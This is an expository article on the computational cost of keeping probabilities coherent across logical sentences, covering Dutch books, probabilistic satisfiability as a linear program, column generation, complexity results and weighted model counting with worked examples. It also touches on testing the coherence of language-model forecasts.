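# What it costs to keep probabilities coherent across logical sentences

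## What coherence demands of a set of beliefs

Probabilistic coherence is the requirement that the probabilities a reasoner gives to related claims fit together. A forecaster who puts rain tomorrow at 70% and a dry day at 50% violates it, whatever the weather turns out to be. The fault is obvious with two claims, but it can be extremely hard to find among several hundred connected by "and", "or" and "not". Finger (2019) recounts in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* that George Boole posed the problem in 1854, in the book that introduced Boolean algebra. Boole asked how to find the probability of an event given the probabilities of other events connected with it. Nils Nilsson brought the problem to artificial intelligence in 1986, and it has become relevant again with language models, which people now ask for probabilities on all sorts of questions, usually one at a time.

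### Sentences and worlds

A sentence here is a statement in a formal or natural language that is either true or false. Some sentences are basic ("the bridge is open") and others combine basic ones ("the bridge is open and the ferry is running"). A world assigns true or false to every basic sentence. Each basic sentence doubles the number of possible worlds because it can be either true or false, so n basic sentences give 2^n worlds. Two give four worlds, and thirty give about a billion.

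A probability distribution over worlds gives each world a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to one. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. A set of stated probabilities is coherent if some single distribution yields all of them. A coherent set usually fits many distributions, and the reasoner need not have any of them in mind.

Suppose a reasoner assigns probability 0.7 to A ("the bridge is open"), 0.6 to B ("the ferry is running") and 0.2 to "A and B". Each number is plausible alone, but together they are incoherent. Adding P(A) and P(B) counts the worlds where both hold twice, so P(A and B) must be subtracted once to get the probability that at least one holds. The result is 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.1, which exceeds the maximum of 1. If P(A) and P(B) stay fixed, P(A and B) must be at least 0.3.

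A set of beliefs can be incoherent even when every smaller part of it is coherent. Finger describes a doctor who thinks that a disease needs at least two of three genes, while studies find each gene in 60% of patients. This gives six beliefs: each of the three genes has probability 0.6, and for each pair of genes, "at least one of these two is present" has probability 1. The six are incoherent because the doctor's hypothesis implies that patients carry at least two of the genes on average, while the studies give an average of 1.8. If any one of the six is dropped, some probability distribution fits the other five.

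Coherence applies to a single reasoner's beliefs, so two people can each be coherent however much they disagree. With a language model, it is less clear what counts as a single reasoner. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), by Isaiah Andrews, handles this by assigning the model a role for each batch of questions ("you are a forecaster") and testing coherence only within that role.

### The same fault as a losing bet

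Incoherence can also be described in terms of money, by treating a stated probability as a price. A reasoner who gives a sentence probability 0.7 regards 0.7 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and will buy or sell at that price. If the reasoner above buys a ticket on A for 0.7, buys one on B for 0.6, and sells one on "A and B" for 0.2, the reasoner has paid a net 1.1.

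| World | Ticket on A brings in | Ticket on B brings in | Reasoner owes on "A and B" | Result after the 1.1 outlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Only A true | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Only B true | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Neither true | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.1 |

The reasoner loses at least 0.1 whatever happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this one, each fair at the reasoner's stated probabilities, that together lose in every world. Stated probabilities for finitely many sentences are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against them, a theorem that goes back to Bruno de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937).

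One half of the theorem has a short proof. If a distribution yields all the prices, then every bet at those prices has an average gain of zero under that distribution, and so does any bundle of them. A bundle that lost in every world would have a negative average gain, so no such bundle exists.

For the other half, M-Phi's *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) gives a geometric proof. The proof represents each world as a point whose coordinates are 1 for the sentences true in it and 0 for the rest. For the three sentences A, B and "A and B", the four worlds are (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,0). The coherent probabilities are the weighted averages of these points, which here fill a solid with four corners. The stated point (0.7, 0.6, 0.2) lies outside it. A flat surface can always separate such a point from the solid, and the coefficients in the surface's equation give the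 stakes. Here the equation is "first coordinate plus second minus third equals 1". The left side is at most 1 in every world but 1.1 at the stated point. The signs of the coefficients match the bets in the table (buy, buy, sell), and the difference of 0.1 is the guaranteed loss.

### Does a possible loss oblige anyone to be coherent?

The Dutch book argument goes beyond the theorem in concluding that a rational person ought to be coherent. Philosophers have disputed that step for decades, and the entry on *Dutch Book Arguments* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects their objections. The reasoner can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. Reversing every bet in a Dutch book gives the incoherent reasoner a sure gain, so incoherence makes sure gains possible as well as sure losses. The argument also needs what M-Phi calls the Package Principle, that someone who ought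 to pay one price for a first bet and another for a second ought to pay the sum for both. A reasoner might accept each bet in the table individually but refuse the three together.

These objections weaken the argument as a warning about losing money, but they don't affect the theorem. A reasoner who refuses the package of bets still holds three numbers that no probability distribution can produce, so the losses are better read as a symptom of incoherence.

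A more serious complaint is that coherence requires probability 1 for every logical truth, including those that nobody has yet recognised. If a long formula is a logical truth, someone who has no idea whether it is and gives it probability 0.5 is open to a Dutch book. Yet according to the Encyclopedia's entry, 0.5 seems more reasonable there than full confidence without evidence. No program can recognise all the truths of arithmetic, so no machine can meet the demand there. A bookmaker may also need to know some very complicated logical truth to make book against such a person. How much incoherence matters therefore depends partly on how much computation the reasoner, and anyone trying to exploit the reasoner, would need to find it.

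### What coherence is good for, and what it leaves out

Incoherent probabilities can cause practical problems even when no one is betting on them. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, describes software that sorts support tickets by asking a model separately how likely it is that the customer wants a refund and how likely it is that the customer wants anything else. The software sends the ticket to billing if the first probability is above a set threshold, and to first-line support if the second is. Kato reports that the documentation of one commercial model showed a question and its negation with probabilities that summed to 1.19. If the two answers are 0.60 and 0.59, any threshold below 0.59 sends the ticket to both teams.

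Calculations that combine incoherent answers go wrong in the same way. The three numbers for A and B give a probability of 1 − 1.1 = −0.1 that neither holds. A planner who would pay 1,000 for a taxi if the bridge is shut and the ferry is not running would then calculate an expected taxi cost of −100.

Coherent beliefs can still be badly wrong. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%. The forecaster puts all the weight on one possible world and every probability follows from it, so no Dutch book exists. But the forecaster lacks accuracy, meaning that the stated probabilities are not close to what happens.

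A forecaster can be calibrated without being coherent. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the occasions on which they say 70%, the event happens 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. In an example of Kato's, an event happens on half of all occasions. A predictor gives it probability 1 when it is going to happen and 0 when it is not, but always gives its negation probability 1/2. Each series of answers is calibrated, but the two probabilities always sum to 1.5 or 0.5 instead of 1. Kato shows that calibration of each answer does guarantee coherence on average. In this example, the mean answers are both 1/2, so they sum to 1.

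Coherence can be tested using only the answers and the logic that connects them, without the outcomes needed to measure accuracy and calibration. The test can therefore be used on questions that will not resolve for years, if the computation is feasible.

### How computer scientists grade difficulty

Computer scientists measure how hard a problem is by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length, such as its cube, which is a million for an input of length 100. Going through all the worlds of 100 basic statements takes about 1.3 × 10^30 steps, and a machine that checked a billion worlds a second would need about 40 trillion years. Computer scientists usually consider a computation feasible if it runs in polynomial time, though there are a few borderline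 cases.

Many logical problems are written in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which is an AND of clauses, each an OR of basic statements or their negations. For example, "(A or B) and (not A or C)" is in CNF. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether any world makes such a formula true. Finding such a world may be hard, but checking a proposed one is easy, since one only has to go through the clauses. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The entry on *Computational Complexity* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares this to a jigsaw, which may take a painstaking search to assemble but only a glance to check.

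NP-complete problems are the hardest problems in NP, because every other NP problem can be translated into any of them in polynomial time. Satisfiability is the standard example, and it remains NP-complete even when each clause has only three literals (3-SAT). A polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The P versus NP question is whether such an algorithm exists. It is still open, but the usual conjecture is that none does.

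Until recently many researchers assumed something stronger, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the number of steps needed for 3-SAT grows like 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that beats that growth rate for clauses of any fixed length, and that counts the satisfying worlds as well as detecting them. Lance Fortnow describes the algorithm in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. It is still far slower than polynomial, and so far it has no practical use. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's settings that it is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers any input that a computer could store.

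The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem, such as counting the worlds that make a CNF formula true. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, since a solution exists exactly when the count is above zero.

All these grades concern the worst case. A particular formula with thousands of basic statements may be easy.

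### Checking, bounding and computing

People speak of "working out the probabilities" for three jobs that cost different amounts.

Checking means deciding whether a given set of probabilities is coherent. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, proved this problem NP-complete. It is at least as hard as satisfiability, because a set of clauses that all have probability 1 is coherent exactly when some world makes all of them true. It is also no harder, even though a distribution has 2^n weights, because a coherent set always has a short proof consisting of a few worlds and their weights. If the reasoner corrects P(A and B) to 0.3, three worlds are enough, with weight 0.3 on the world where A and B are both true, 0.4 on the one where only A is true, and 0.3 on the one where only B is true. Incoherence in general has no proof that is as easy to check.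 A Dutch book is short to write down, but confirming it requires showing that it loses in every world. In practice, the check is a linear program, a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities.

In bounding, the task Boole described, the reasoner has coherent probabilities for some sentences and wants to know which probabilities they permit for a new one. From P(A) = 0.7 and P(B) = 0.6 alone, P(A and B) can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. The reasoner can find such limits through a series of coherence checks, trying different values for the new sentence to narrow down the range. Georgakopoulos and colleagues therefore treat bounding as a variant of checking coherence. The range may also be too wide to use. For example, if ten claims each have probability 0.9, their conjunction can have any probability between 0 and 0.9.

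Computing starts from one fully specified distribution and finds the probability of a sentence under it. Suppose the reasoner adds the assumption that A and B are independent. The four worlds then have probabilities 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12, so P(A and B) is 0.42 and P(A or B) is 0.88. Answers computed from one distribution are always coherent with each other, so they don't need checking. They can still be wrong if the independence assumption is false, as it might be for bridges and ferries, since a storm can close both. The hard part is now summing over worlds. If every basic statement is an independent fair coin toss, the probability of a CNF is the number of worlds that make it true divided by 2^n, so computing it exactly is a #P counting problem. For example, "(A or B) and (not A or C)" is true in four of the eight worlds, so its probability is one half. With a hundred basic statements,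 the sum has about 10^30 terms, unless the structure of the formula allows a shortcut.

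## Checking whether stated probabilities are coherent

Computer scientists call the checking problem probabilistic satisfiability, or PSAT. Boole found the conditions that coherent probabilities must meet, which he called the "conditions of possible experience", by eliminating unknowns from a system one at a time. In *Probabilistic Satisfiability with Imprecise Probabilities* (1999), Hansen, Jaumard and colleagues credit Theodore Hailperin with restating the problem as a linear program in 1965. Several others, including Nilsson in 1986, later arrived at the same program.

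### One unknown for every world

The unknowns in the program are the weights of the worlds. Each stated probability gives one equation, which requires the weights of the worlds where the sentence is true to add up to that probability. One more equation makes all the weights add up to 1, and no weight may be negative.

For the bridge (A) and the ferry (B) there are four unknowns. Let w1 be the weight of the world where both are in service, w2 that of the world with only the bridge, w3 that of the world with only the ferry, and w4 that of the world with neither. The stated probabilities of 0.7 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.2 for "A and B" give

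- w1 + w2 + w3 + w4 = 1
- w1 + w2 = 0.7
- w1 + w3 = 0.6
- w1 = 0.2

The last equation gives w1 = 0.2, the two before it give w2 = 0.5 and w3 = 0.4, and the first then gives w4 = −0.1. A weight can't be negative, so the three probabilities are incoherent. With 0.35 in place of 0.2, the weights are 0.35, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.05, and the probabilities are coherent.

The program can also take a range such as "between 0.6 and 0.7", which replaces an equation with two inequalities. It can take conditional probabilities too, because they also give linear equations. For example, "B has probability 0.9 if A is true" means that the worlds where both A and B are true have 0.9 times the total weight of the worlds where A is true.

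With k sentences about n basic statements, the program has k + 1 equations and 2^n unknowns. The unknowns usually far outnumber the equations, so the equations alone have infinitely many solutions, and the task is to find one without negative weights.

### Why a few worlds are enough

The short proof that a set is coherent never needs more than k + 1 worlds, a result that Georgakopoulos and colleagues take from the theory of linear programming. Each world contributes a column of k + 1 numbers to the equations: a 1 for the total, then a 1 or 0 for each sentence. If a distribution uses more than k + 1 worlds, their columns are linearly dependent, so weight can be shifted among those worlds without changing any of the k + 1 sums. Because the total stays the same, the shift must take weight away from some of the worlds. Continuing it until one of them reaches zero leaves a distribution that uses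 one fewer world. This step can be repeated until at most k + 1 worlds remain.

A coherence check looks for any distribution that fits the stated probabilities, even an implausible one. Suppose two coins each have probability 1/2 of heads. A distribution that gives weight 1/4 to each of the four possible worlds fits, and so does one that gives weight 1/2 to each of the two worlds where the coins agree and none to the other two. The second distribution is implausible, because it means the coins always match, but it still proves that the two probabilities are coherent.

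The weights also need only a moderate number of digits. To prove that 300 probabilities over 140 basic statements are coherent, one can list 301 worlds, or about 42,000 true-or-false entries, with a weight for each world. The full distribution would have about 10^42 weights. A computer can check the short version quickly, which is why PSAT is in NP.

### Harder than ordinary satisfiability

Adding probabilities can make an easy logical problem hard. Ordinary satisfiability is easy when no clause has more than two literals (basic statements or their negations). If one literal in such a clause is false, the other must be true, and a program can follow the resulting chains of forced choices in polynomial time. Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that probabilistic satisfiability (PSAT) remains NP-complete even with this two-literal limit.

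Their proof turns an NP-complete colouring puzzle into a set of beliefs. The puzzle is to colour the points of a network red, green or blue so that no two linked points match. Each point gets three basic statements ("this point is red", and so on), each with probability 1/3. Clauses with probability 1 state that no point has two colours and that no linked points share one, and each of these clauses needs only two literals. The clauses alone could be satisfied by leaving every point uncoloured, but the probabilities rule that out. A point's three colours exclude each other, so their probabilities add up to 1, and the point must have a colour in every world with positive probability. Every such world is therefore a correct colouring. Conversely, if a correct colouring exists, rotating its colours gives three worlds, and assigning each a probability of 1/3 yields all the stated probabilities.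 A puzzle with 50 points and 100 links becomes a set of 600 beliefs, each involving at most two basic statements.

The hard cases depend on loops in the network that links any two basic statements appearing in the same clause. When clauses have at most two literals, Georgakopoulos and colleagues can check coherence in polynomial time if the network is a tree or, more generally, outerplanar, meaning that it can be drawn flat without crossings and with every point on the outside edge. In *Easy Cases of Probabilistic Satisfiability*, Andersen and Pretolani (2001) extended the easy cases to networks that are close to trees in a precise sense, and gave a linear-time algorithm for one class of formulas without cycles.

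### Adding worlds one at a time

Practical solvers use column generation to avoid writing out all 2^n columns. They start with a few worlds, find the best weights for those, and then look for another world that would improve the result. In Finger's version, the solver minimizes the weight on forbidden worlds, which are those that make a sentence of probability 1 false. The beliefs are coherent exactly when that weight can be reduced to zero.

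The doctor from the previous section is a small example. The doctor thinks that a disease needs at least two of three genes, while studies find each gene in 60% of patients.

1. Start with worlds that reproduce the three 60% figures and ignore the doctor's hypothesis. Weight 0.6 on the world with all three genes and 0.4 on the world with none will do. The hypothesis forbids the second world, so the forbidden weight is 0.4.
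2. Solve the program for the worlds in the list. The solution comes with a set of "dual values", one per equation, from which one can calculate how much the forbidden weight would change if some new world entered the list.
3. Search for a permitted world that would lower the forbidden weight, add it, and solve again. Here the useful additions are the three worlds with exactly two genes. Once they are all in, the best weights are 0.3 on each of them and 0.1 on the world with no genes.
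4. Stop when the forbidden weight reaches zero or the search finds nothing. At this point, a unit of weight on a world with g genes would change the forbidden weight by g/2 − 1. Only a world with fewer than two genes would lower it, and every permitted world has at least two. The forbidden weight is stuck at 0.1, so the beliefs are incoherent.

The final dual values also give the stakes of a Dutch book. A bettor buys half a ticket on each gene at the doctor's price of 0.6 per ticket, and sells the doctor half a ticket on each statement "at least one of these two genes is present" at 1 per ticket. The bettor gains at least 0.1 in all eight worlds. Each round of column generation can be read as proposing a bet and then searching for a world in which it fails.

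That search is the hard part of the check. Georgakopoulos and colleagues showed that it is a case of maximum satisfiability, in which each clause has a weight, possibly negative, and the task is to find the world where the true clauses have the greatest total weight. This problem is NP-hard even with two literals per clause. If a solver could do each search instantly, the rest of the check would take little computation. With the ellipsoid algorithm, a linear programming method, the number of searches grows only slightly faster than the square of the number of clauses.

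While the solver is still making progress, it can use any world that improves the result, so a quick method without guarantees is enough to find one. To declare a set incoherent, the solver must establish that no such world exists, and Hansen and colleagues note that this takes an exact algorithm at least once. They found the exact search manageable in practice, because most of the dual values are zero by then and few terms remain to optimise. Later programs use a satisfiability solver for the search. Those solvers rely on learning a new clause from each dead end, and Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, predicts that the algorithm behind the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis will never beat this technique.

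On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming* (Kalai, 2026) describes it along with several other results. Linear programs already had polynomial-time algorithms, but Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the guaranteed limit on arithmetic steps grew with the number of digits needed to write the program's numbers. A strongly polynomial algorithm removes that dependence.

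The main difficulty in checking coherence is the number of columns in the basic linear program. With n basic statements there are 2^n columns, so an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of columns is exponential in n. Ten basic statements give 1,024 columns, which any modern solver can handle, but with a hundred, a computer could not write the program down. The precision of the entries is not a problem, because people state probabilities to two or three decimal places and the other entries are all 0 or 1. *Revealed Rationality* tests language models with an explicit linear program of this kind, whose running time is polynomial in the number of worlds.

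### Where the hard cases lie

Early attempts to program PSAT gave it a reputation for being very hard, but column generation did better than that reputation suggests. Hansen and colleagues report that an early run with 200 sentences, 20 of them conditional, took 30 minutes on a workstation of the time. By 1999 they could handle up to 500 unconditional sentences.

Finger and De Bona (2011), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability: Logic-based Algorithms and Phase Transition*, then studied which problems take longest to solve. They generated random problems that gave probabilities to a few basic statements and probability 1 to many three-literal clauses, and varied the ratio of clauses to basic statements. Nearly every problem is coherent when there are relatively few clauses and incoherent when there are many, and in both cases the solver quickly finds a distribution or proves that none exists. Solving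 times peak in a narrow band between these extremes, where about half the problems are coherent. Physicists call this kind of change a phase transition. With 150 basic statements and 12 probabilities, the band was centred on 3.9 clauses per basic statement, compared with about 4.3 for ordinary satisfiability with three-literal clauses. The ratio is lower because probabilities add constraints, so it takes fewer clauses to make a problem incoherent.

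The solver could handle larger problems away from the peak. It took 0.76 seconds to find a distribution for a coherent problem with 400 basic statements, 400 clauses and 50 probabilities, and 29.4 seconds to show that a problem with 200 basic statements, 800 clauses and 100 probabilities was incoherent. Finger and De Bona also tried translating whole problems into ordinary satisfiability, but this was so slow that problems with 40 basic statements and only six probabilities were almost impractical near the peak. All these times are out of date, since the underlying satisfiability solver is from 2001.

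Newer work mostly deals with richer kinds of belief. De Bona, Cozman and Finger (2015), in *Generalized probabilistic satisfiability through integer programming*, built a solver that accepts statements such as "either A has probability at least 0.5 or B has probability below 0.2". It uses the short proof directly, by treating the entries of a few worlds as unknowns in an integer program. On random problems with 50 and 100 basic statements, they saw the same peak in solving time, and incoherent problems took longer than coherent ones. *Extending Description Logic EL++ with Linear Constraints on the Probability of Axioms* (2019) applied column generation to a language for defining concepts and the relations between them. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) reduced a problem in game theory to PSAT and noted that the peak still had no theoretical explanation.

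It is hard to say from these results how long it would take to check an actual reasoner's beliefs. The NP-completeness proof shows that no fast algorithm can check every set of beliefs, provided that P and NP differ, but it doesn't show how common the hard sets are. A forecaster's beliefs about elections in twenty countries may fall into twenty groups with no basic statements in common, in which case the forecaster can check each group separately. But hard cases can also arise in practical problems. Fitting exams into three time slots so that no student has a clash is a form of the colouring problem, and someone with beliefs about such a timetable could face the worst case without noticing.

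Random problems are misleading in other ways. Every clause in Finger and De Bona's tests had exactly three literals, while real beliefs vary in length. Gent and Walsh found in *The SAT Phase Transition* that the difficulty of ordinary satisfiability problems varies much more when clause lengths are mixed, so an average time is less informative. Near the peak, the larger test also had 12 probabilities and nearly 600 certain clauses, whereas a person or a language model is more likely to have uncertain opinions on thousands of questions and to know relatively few strict rules that connect them.

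### What the stated probabilities imply about a new sentence

The same linear program can bound the probability that a coherent set of beliefs allows for a new sentence. A solver minimises and then maximises the total weight of the worlds where the new sentence is true. For "A and B", let t be the weight of the world where both are true. The other three worlds have weights 0.7 − t, 0.6 − t and t − 0.3. None of these can be negative, which gives the range of 0.3 to 0.6 for t.

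Sometimes the range is narrow enough to be useful. In 1851 Boole posed a problem about two causes and an effect that never occurs without at least one of them. If the causes have probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and the effect occurs together with the first with probability 0.3 and together with the second with probability 0.2, then the general solution that Hansen and colleagues give for an extended version of the problem puts the effect's probability between 0.3 and 0.5. Such solutions are lists of inequalities, and each non-redundant inequality corresponds to a flat face of the solid formed by all coherent probabilities. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) characterises those faces for any set of events.

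The range is often nearly useless. Suppose a storm has probability 0.3, and the ferry is cancelled with probability 0.9 if there is a storm. The probability that the ferry is cancelled can then be anything from 0.27 to 0.97. Hansen and colleagues show that, in general, the range has width 1 − a when the condition has probability a. Here the width is 0.7, the probability of no storm, because the reasoner hasn't stated how likely a cancellation is without one. No algorithm can narrow the range, because every value in it is consistent with the stated beliefs.

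A reasoner who wants a single number has to add an assumption, such as independence. If ten claims each have probability 0.9, the probability of their conjunction can be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, but under independence it is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The assumption may make the computation harder, though. If two sentences are independent but neither probability is known, the constraint multiplies two unknowns, so the program is no longer linear and ordinary column generation does not apply.

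The reasoner can also choose the distribution with maximum entropy, which Nilsson discussed in 1986. The entropy of a distribution is −Σ w log w, summed over the weights of the worlds, and it is greatest when the weight is spread as evenly as the stated probabilities allow. For the bridge and the ferry, this rule gives 0.42, the same answer as independence. For the storm, it sets the probability of cancellation on a calm day to one half, which is unrealistically high, and so gives an overall probability of 0.27 + 0.35 = 0.62. The answer also depends on how the reasoner divides the possibilities. If the reasoner also distinguishes late ferries from on-time ones, calm days have three outcomes instead of two, and the overall probability of cancellation falls to about 0.50.

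Maximum entropy also loses the advantage of the short proof, because it puts weight on every world that the stated beliefs leave possible, and a solver can no longer use just k + 1 of them. If every stated sentence has probability 1, the rule gives equal weight to all the worlds where those sentences are true, and the probability of a new sentence is the fraction of those worlds in which it holds. Finding that fraction exactly requires counting worlds, which is a #P problem.

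## Computing an exact probability: the theory of counting

Computing a probability from one fully specified distribution means summing over worlds. Computer scientists call the standard form of this sum weighted model counting, where a "model" is a world.

### Weighted model counting

The input is a CNF formula F and a weight for every literal, so each basic statement has one weight for being true and another for being false. Peng, Sheng and Xiao (2025), in *New Algorithms for #2-SAT and #3-SAT*, define the count as

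WMC(F, w) = Σ ( ∏ w(x) · ∏ w(not y) )

The sum runs over the worlds in which F is true. Within each world, x runs over the true basic statements and y over the false ones. If all the weights are 1, the result is the number of worlds that make F true. If each basic statement has weight p when true and 1 − p when false, the result is the probability of F, assuming the statements are independent.

Real beliefs are rarely independent, but extra basic statements can take care of that. A Bayesian network, the usual way to write down a distribution over connected statements, gives each statement a table of probabilities that depend on a few other statements, its parents. Suppose a storm (S) has probability 0.3, and the operator cancels the ferry (C) with probability 0.9 in a storm and 0.1 on a calm day. The translation adds two independent coins. Coin X has weights 0.9 and 0.1 and decides about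 cancellation in a storm. Coin Y has weights 0.1 and 0.9 and decides on a calm day. Four clauses connect them to C:

- "(not S or not X or C) and (not S or X or not C)" makes C match X in a storm.
- "(S or not Y or C) and (S or Y or not C)" makes C match Y on a calm day.

C has weight 1 whether true or false. To find the probability of a cancellation, the reasoner adds C as a clause and counts. The worlds with a storm contribute 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and the calm ones 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, for a total of 0.34. A conditional probability is the ratio of two counts. For a storm given a cancellation, it is 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. In general, the translation needs one coin for each row of each table, so the formula is not much larger than the network.

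A weighted knowledge base has rules instead of tables. Each rule has a factor that multiplies the weight of every world that obeys it. Suppose the only rule is "if there is a storm, the operator cancels the ferry", with factor 9. The translation adds a statement R that is true exactly when the rule holds, with weight 9 if true and 1 if false. Three of the four worlds obey the rule and have weight 9, and the world with a storm and no cancellation has weight 1. The weights total 28, and the two worlds with a cancellation have a combined weight of 18, so the probability of a cancellation is 18/28, or about 0.64. Even an unconditional probability takes two counts here, because the weights don't add up to 1, and computing the total can be as hard as any other part of the calculation.

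Weighted counting is not fundamentally harder than plain counting. To represent a statement with probability 3/4, one can toss two fair coins and make the statement true unless both land tails. Any probability with a few binary digits needs only a few coins, so results about plain counting carry over to probabilities.

### Why exact answers are hard

Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the worlds that satisfy a CNF formula is #P-complete, meaning that it is in #P and every other #P problem can be translated into it in polynomial time. A general polynomial-time method for computing exact probabilities could therefore also count the correct colourings of any network and the valid timetables of any school. If P and NP differ, no such method exists.

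Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. Suppose a ferry company has n crews and n vessels, and each crew is qualified for some of the vessels. Polynomial-time algorithms can find a way to staff the whole fleet or show that none exists. The number of ways to do it is the permanent of a matrix with a row for each crew and a column for each vessel. An entry is 1 if the crew can sail the vessel and 0 if not. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. Valiant showed that computing the permanent is #P-complete even when every entry is 0 or 1, as Fortnow recounts in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

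The entries can be any numbers. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has permanent 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10.

Any permanent is also a weighted model count. Take one basic statement for each entry of the matrix, "crew i sails vessel j". Its weight is the entry if the statement is true and 1 if it is false. Then add clauses for two requirements:

- Each row has at least one chosen entry. For the 2 × 2 matrix, these clauses are "(x11 or x12)" and "(x21 or x22)".
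- Each column has at most one chosen entry, which takes one clause for each pair in the column: "(not x11 or not x21)" and "(not x12 or not x22)".

The n rows require at least n chosen entries and the n columns allow at most n, so exactly n are chosen, one in each row and one in each column. Of the 16 worlds in the example, only two satisfy all the clauses. The one with x11 and x22 chosen has weight 1 × 4 = 4, and the one with x12 and x21 chosen has weight 2 × 3 = 6, so the count is 10, as it should be. A 10 × 10 matrix gives 100 basic statements and 460 clauses.

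A theorem of Seinosuke Toda's places exact counting well above NP. Satisfiability is the question of whether a world of a certain kind exists. It is harder to decide whether some crew rota works for every possible combination of absences, and longer questions can keep alternating "there is" with "for every". The polynomial hierarchy contains all questions of this type with a fixed number of alternations. Toda showed that a polynomial-time program could answer any of them if it could look up exact counts. Checking coherence is NP-complete, so it is only on the first level of the hierarchy. A reasoner with an instant satisfiability solver could therefore check coherence quickly, but nobody knows how to use such a solver to compute exact probabilities in polynomial time.

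Some of this difficulty comes from requiring an exact answer. If a formula about 100 fair coins is true in only one world, its probability is 2^−100, and an exact method has to distinguish that from 0, even though a planner would treat the two numbers as the same. But approximation also has hardness results, so rounding doesn't remove the problem.

### Treewidth

Valiant's and Toda's theorems are about methods that must work on every formula. Many formulas are far easier than the hardest ones, and treewidth is the usual measure of how much easier.

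Take a timetable of 100 sailings in which at least one of any two consecutive sailings runs. Each clause mentions two neighbouring sailings. Checking every world would take 2^100 steps, but a program can instead work through the timetable one sailing at a time, keeping two counts. The "running" count is the number of ways to settle the sailings so far with the latest one running, and the "cancelled" count is the number with the latest one cancelled. After the first sailing, both are 1. At each further sailing, the new "running" count is the sum of the old two, because a running sailing can follow either kind. The new "cancelled" count is the old "running" count. This gives 2 and 1, then 3 and 2, then 5 and 3. After 100 sailings the total is about 9.3 × 10^20 worlds, and the program has done about a hundred additions. For a weighted count, it also multiplies by each sailing's weight at each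 step.

The program can drop the early sailings from memory because no later clause mentions them. Treewidth measures how much a program has to keep in memory when the clauses don't form a simple line. The definition puts the basic statements into overlapping groups and connects the groups in a tree. Each clause must have all its statements together in at least one group, and the groups that contain any given statement must form one connected part of the tree. The width of such an arrangement is the size of its largest group minus one, and the formula's treewidth is the smallest width possible. The timetable has treewidth 1, since the groups can be sailings 1 and 2, sailings 2 and 3, and so on.

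The program works from the tips of the tree towards a root. For each group, it keeps a table with one entry for every true-or-false assignment to the group's statements. Each entry holds the total weight of everything the program has processed so far that fits that assignment. When a statement appears in no later group, the program adds its "true" and "false" entries together and drops the statement. Where branches meet, the program multiplies their tables.

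With treewidth t, no table needs more than 2^(t+1) entries, so the time grows exponentially with t but only linearly with the number of groups. A formula with 10,000 basic statements and treewidth 10 needs about 20 million table entries. If the 10,000 statements instead form a square grid, with a clause for each pair of neighbours, the treewidth is 100 and a single table can have more than 10^30 entries. Finding the best arrangement is NP-hard, so in practice programs use a good one that may not be the best.

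Peng and colleagues use a version in which the groups form a line. For a line of width p, an algorithm by Samer and Szeider takes 2^p steps times a polynomial. The width is moderate whenever each basic statement shares clauses with few others. If none shares clauses with more than three others, the width is at most slightly over n/6 for large n, which reduces the number of steps from about 2^n to about 2^(n/6).

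### How fast the worst case grows

Formulas with a high treewidth still need a general method, and researchers have gradually improved on trying all 2^n worlds. When no clause has more than three literals, a 2007 algorithm by Kutzkov computes the weighted count in 1.6423^n steps, ignoring polynomial factors. Peng and colleagues proved a bound of 1.4423^m, where m is the number of clauses. Their algorithm simplifies the formula, then picks a statement that occurs in many clauses, counts once with it true and once with it false, and adds the weighted results. When only statements with few occurrences remain, it switches to the line of groups.

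The clause-based bound is lower than Kutzkov's for formulas with few clauses. With 50 basic statements and 60 clauses, it is about 3.5 billion steps, compared with 59 billion for Kutzkov's bound and 10^15 for trying every world. Beyond about 1.35 clauses per basic statement, Kutzkov's bound is lower. With 200 clauses, the clause-based bound is about 10^32 steps, more than trying every world would take.

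These bounds are all exponential, with a fixed number above 1 raised to the power of n or m. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, implied that no algorithm could do fundamentally better. Fortnow gives the running time of the OpenAI algorithm that refuted it on Computational Complexity as

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

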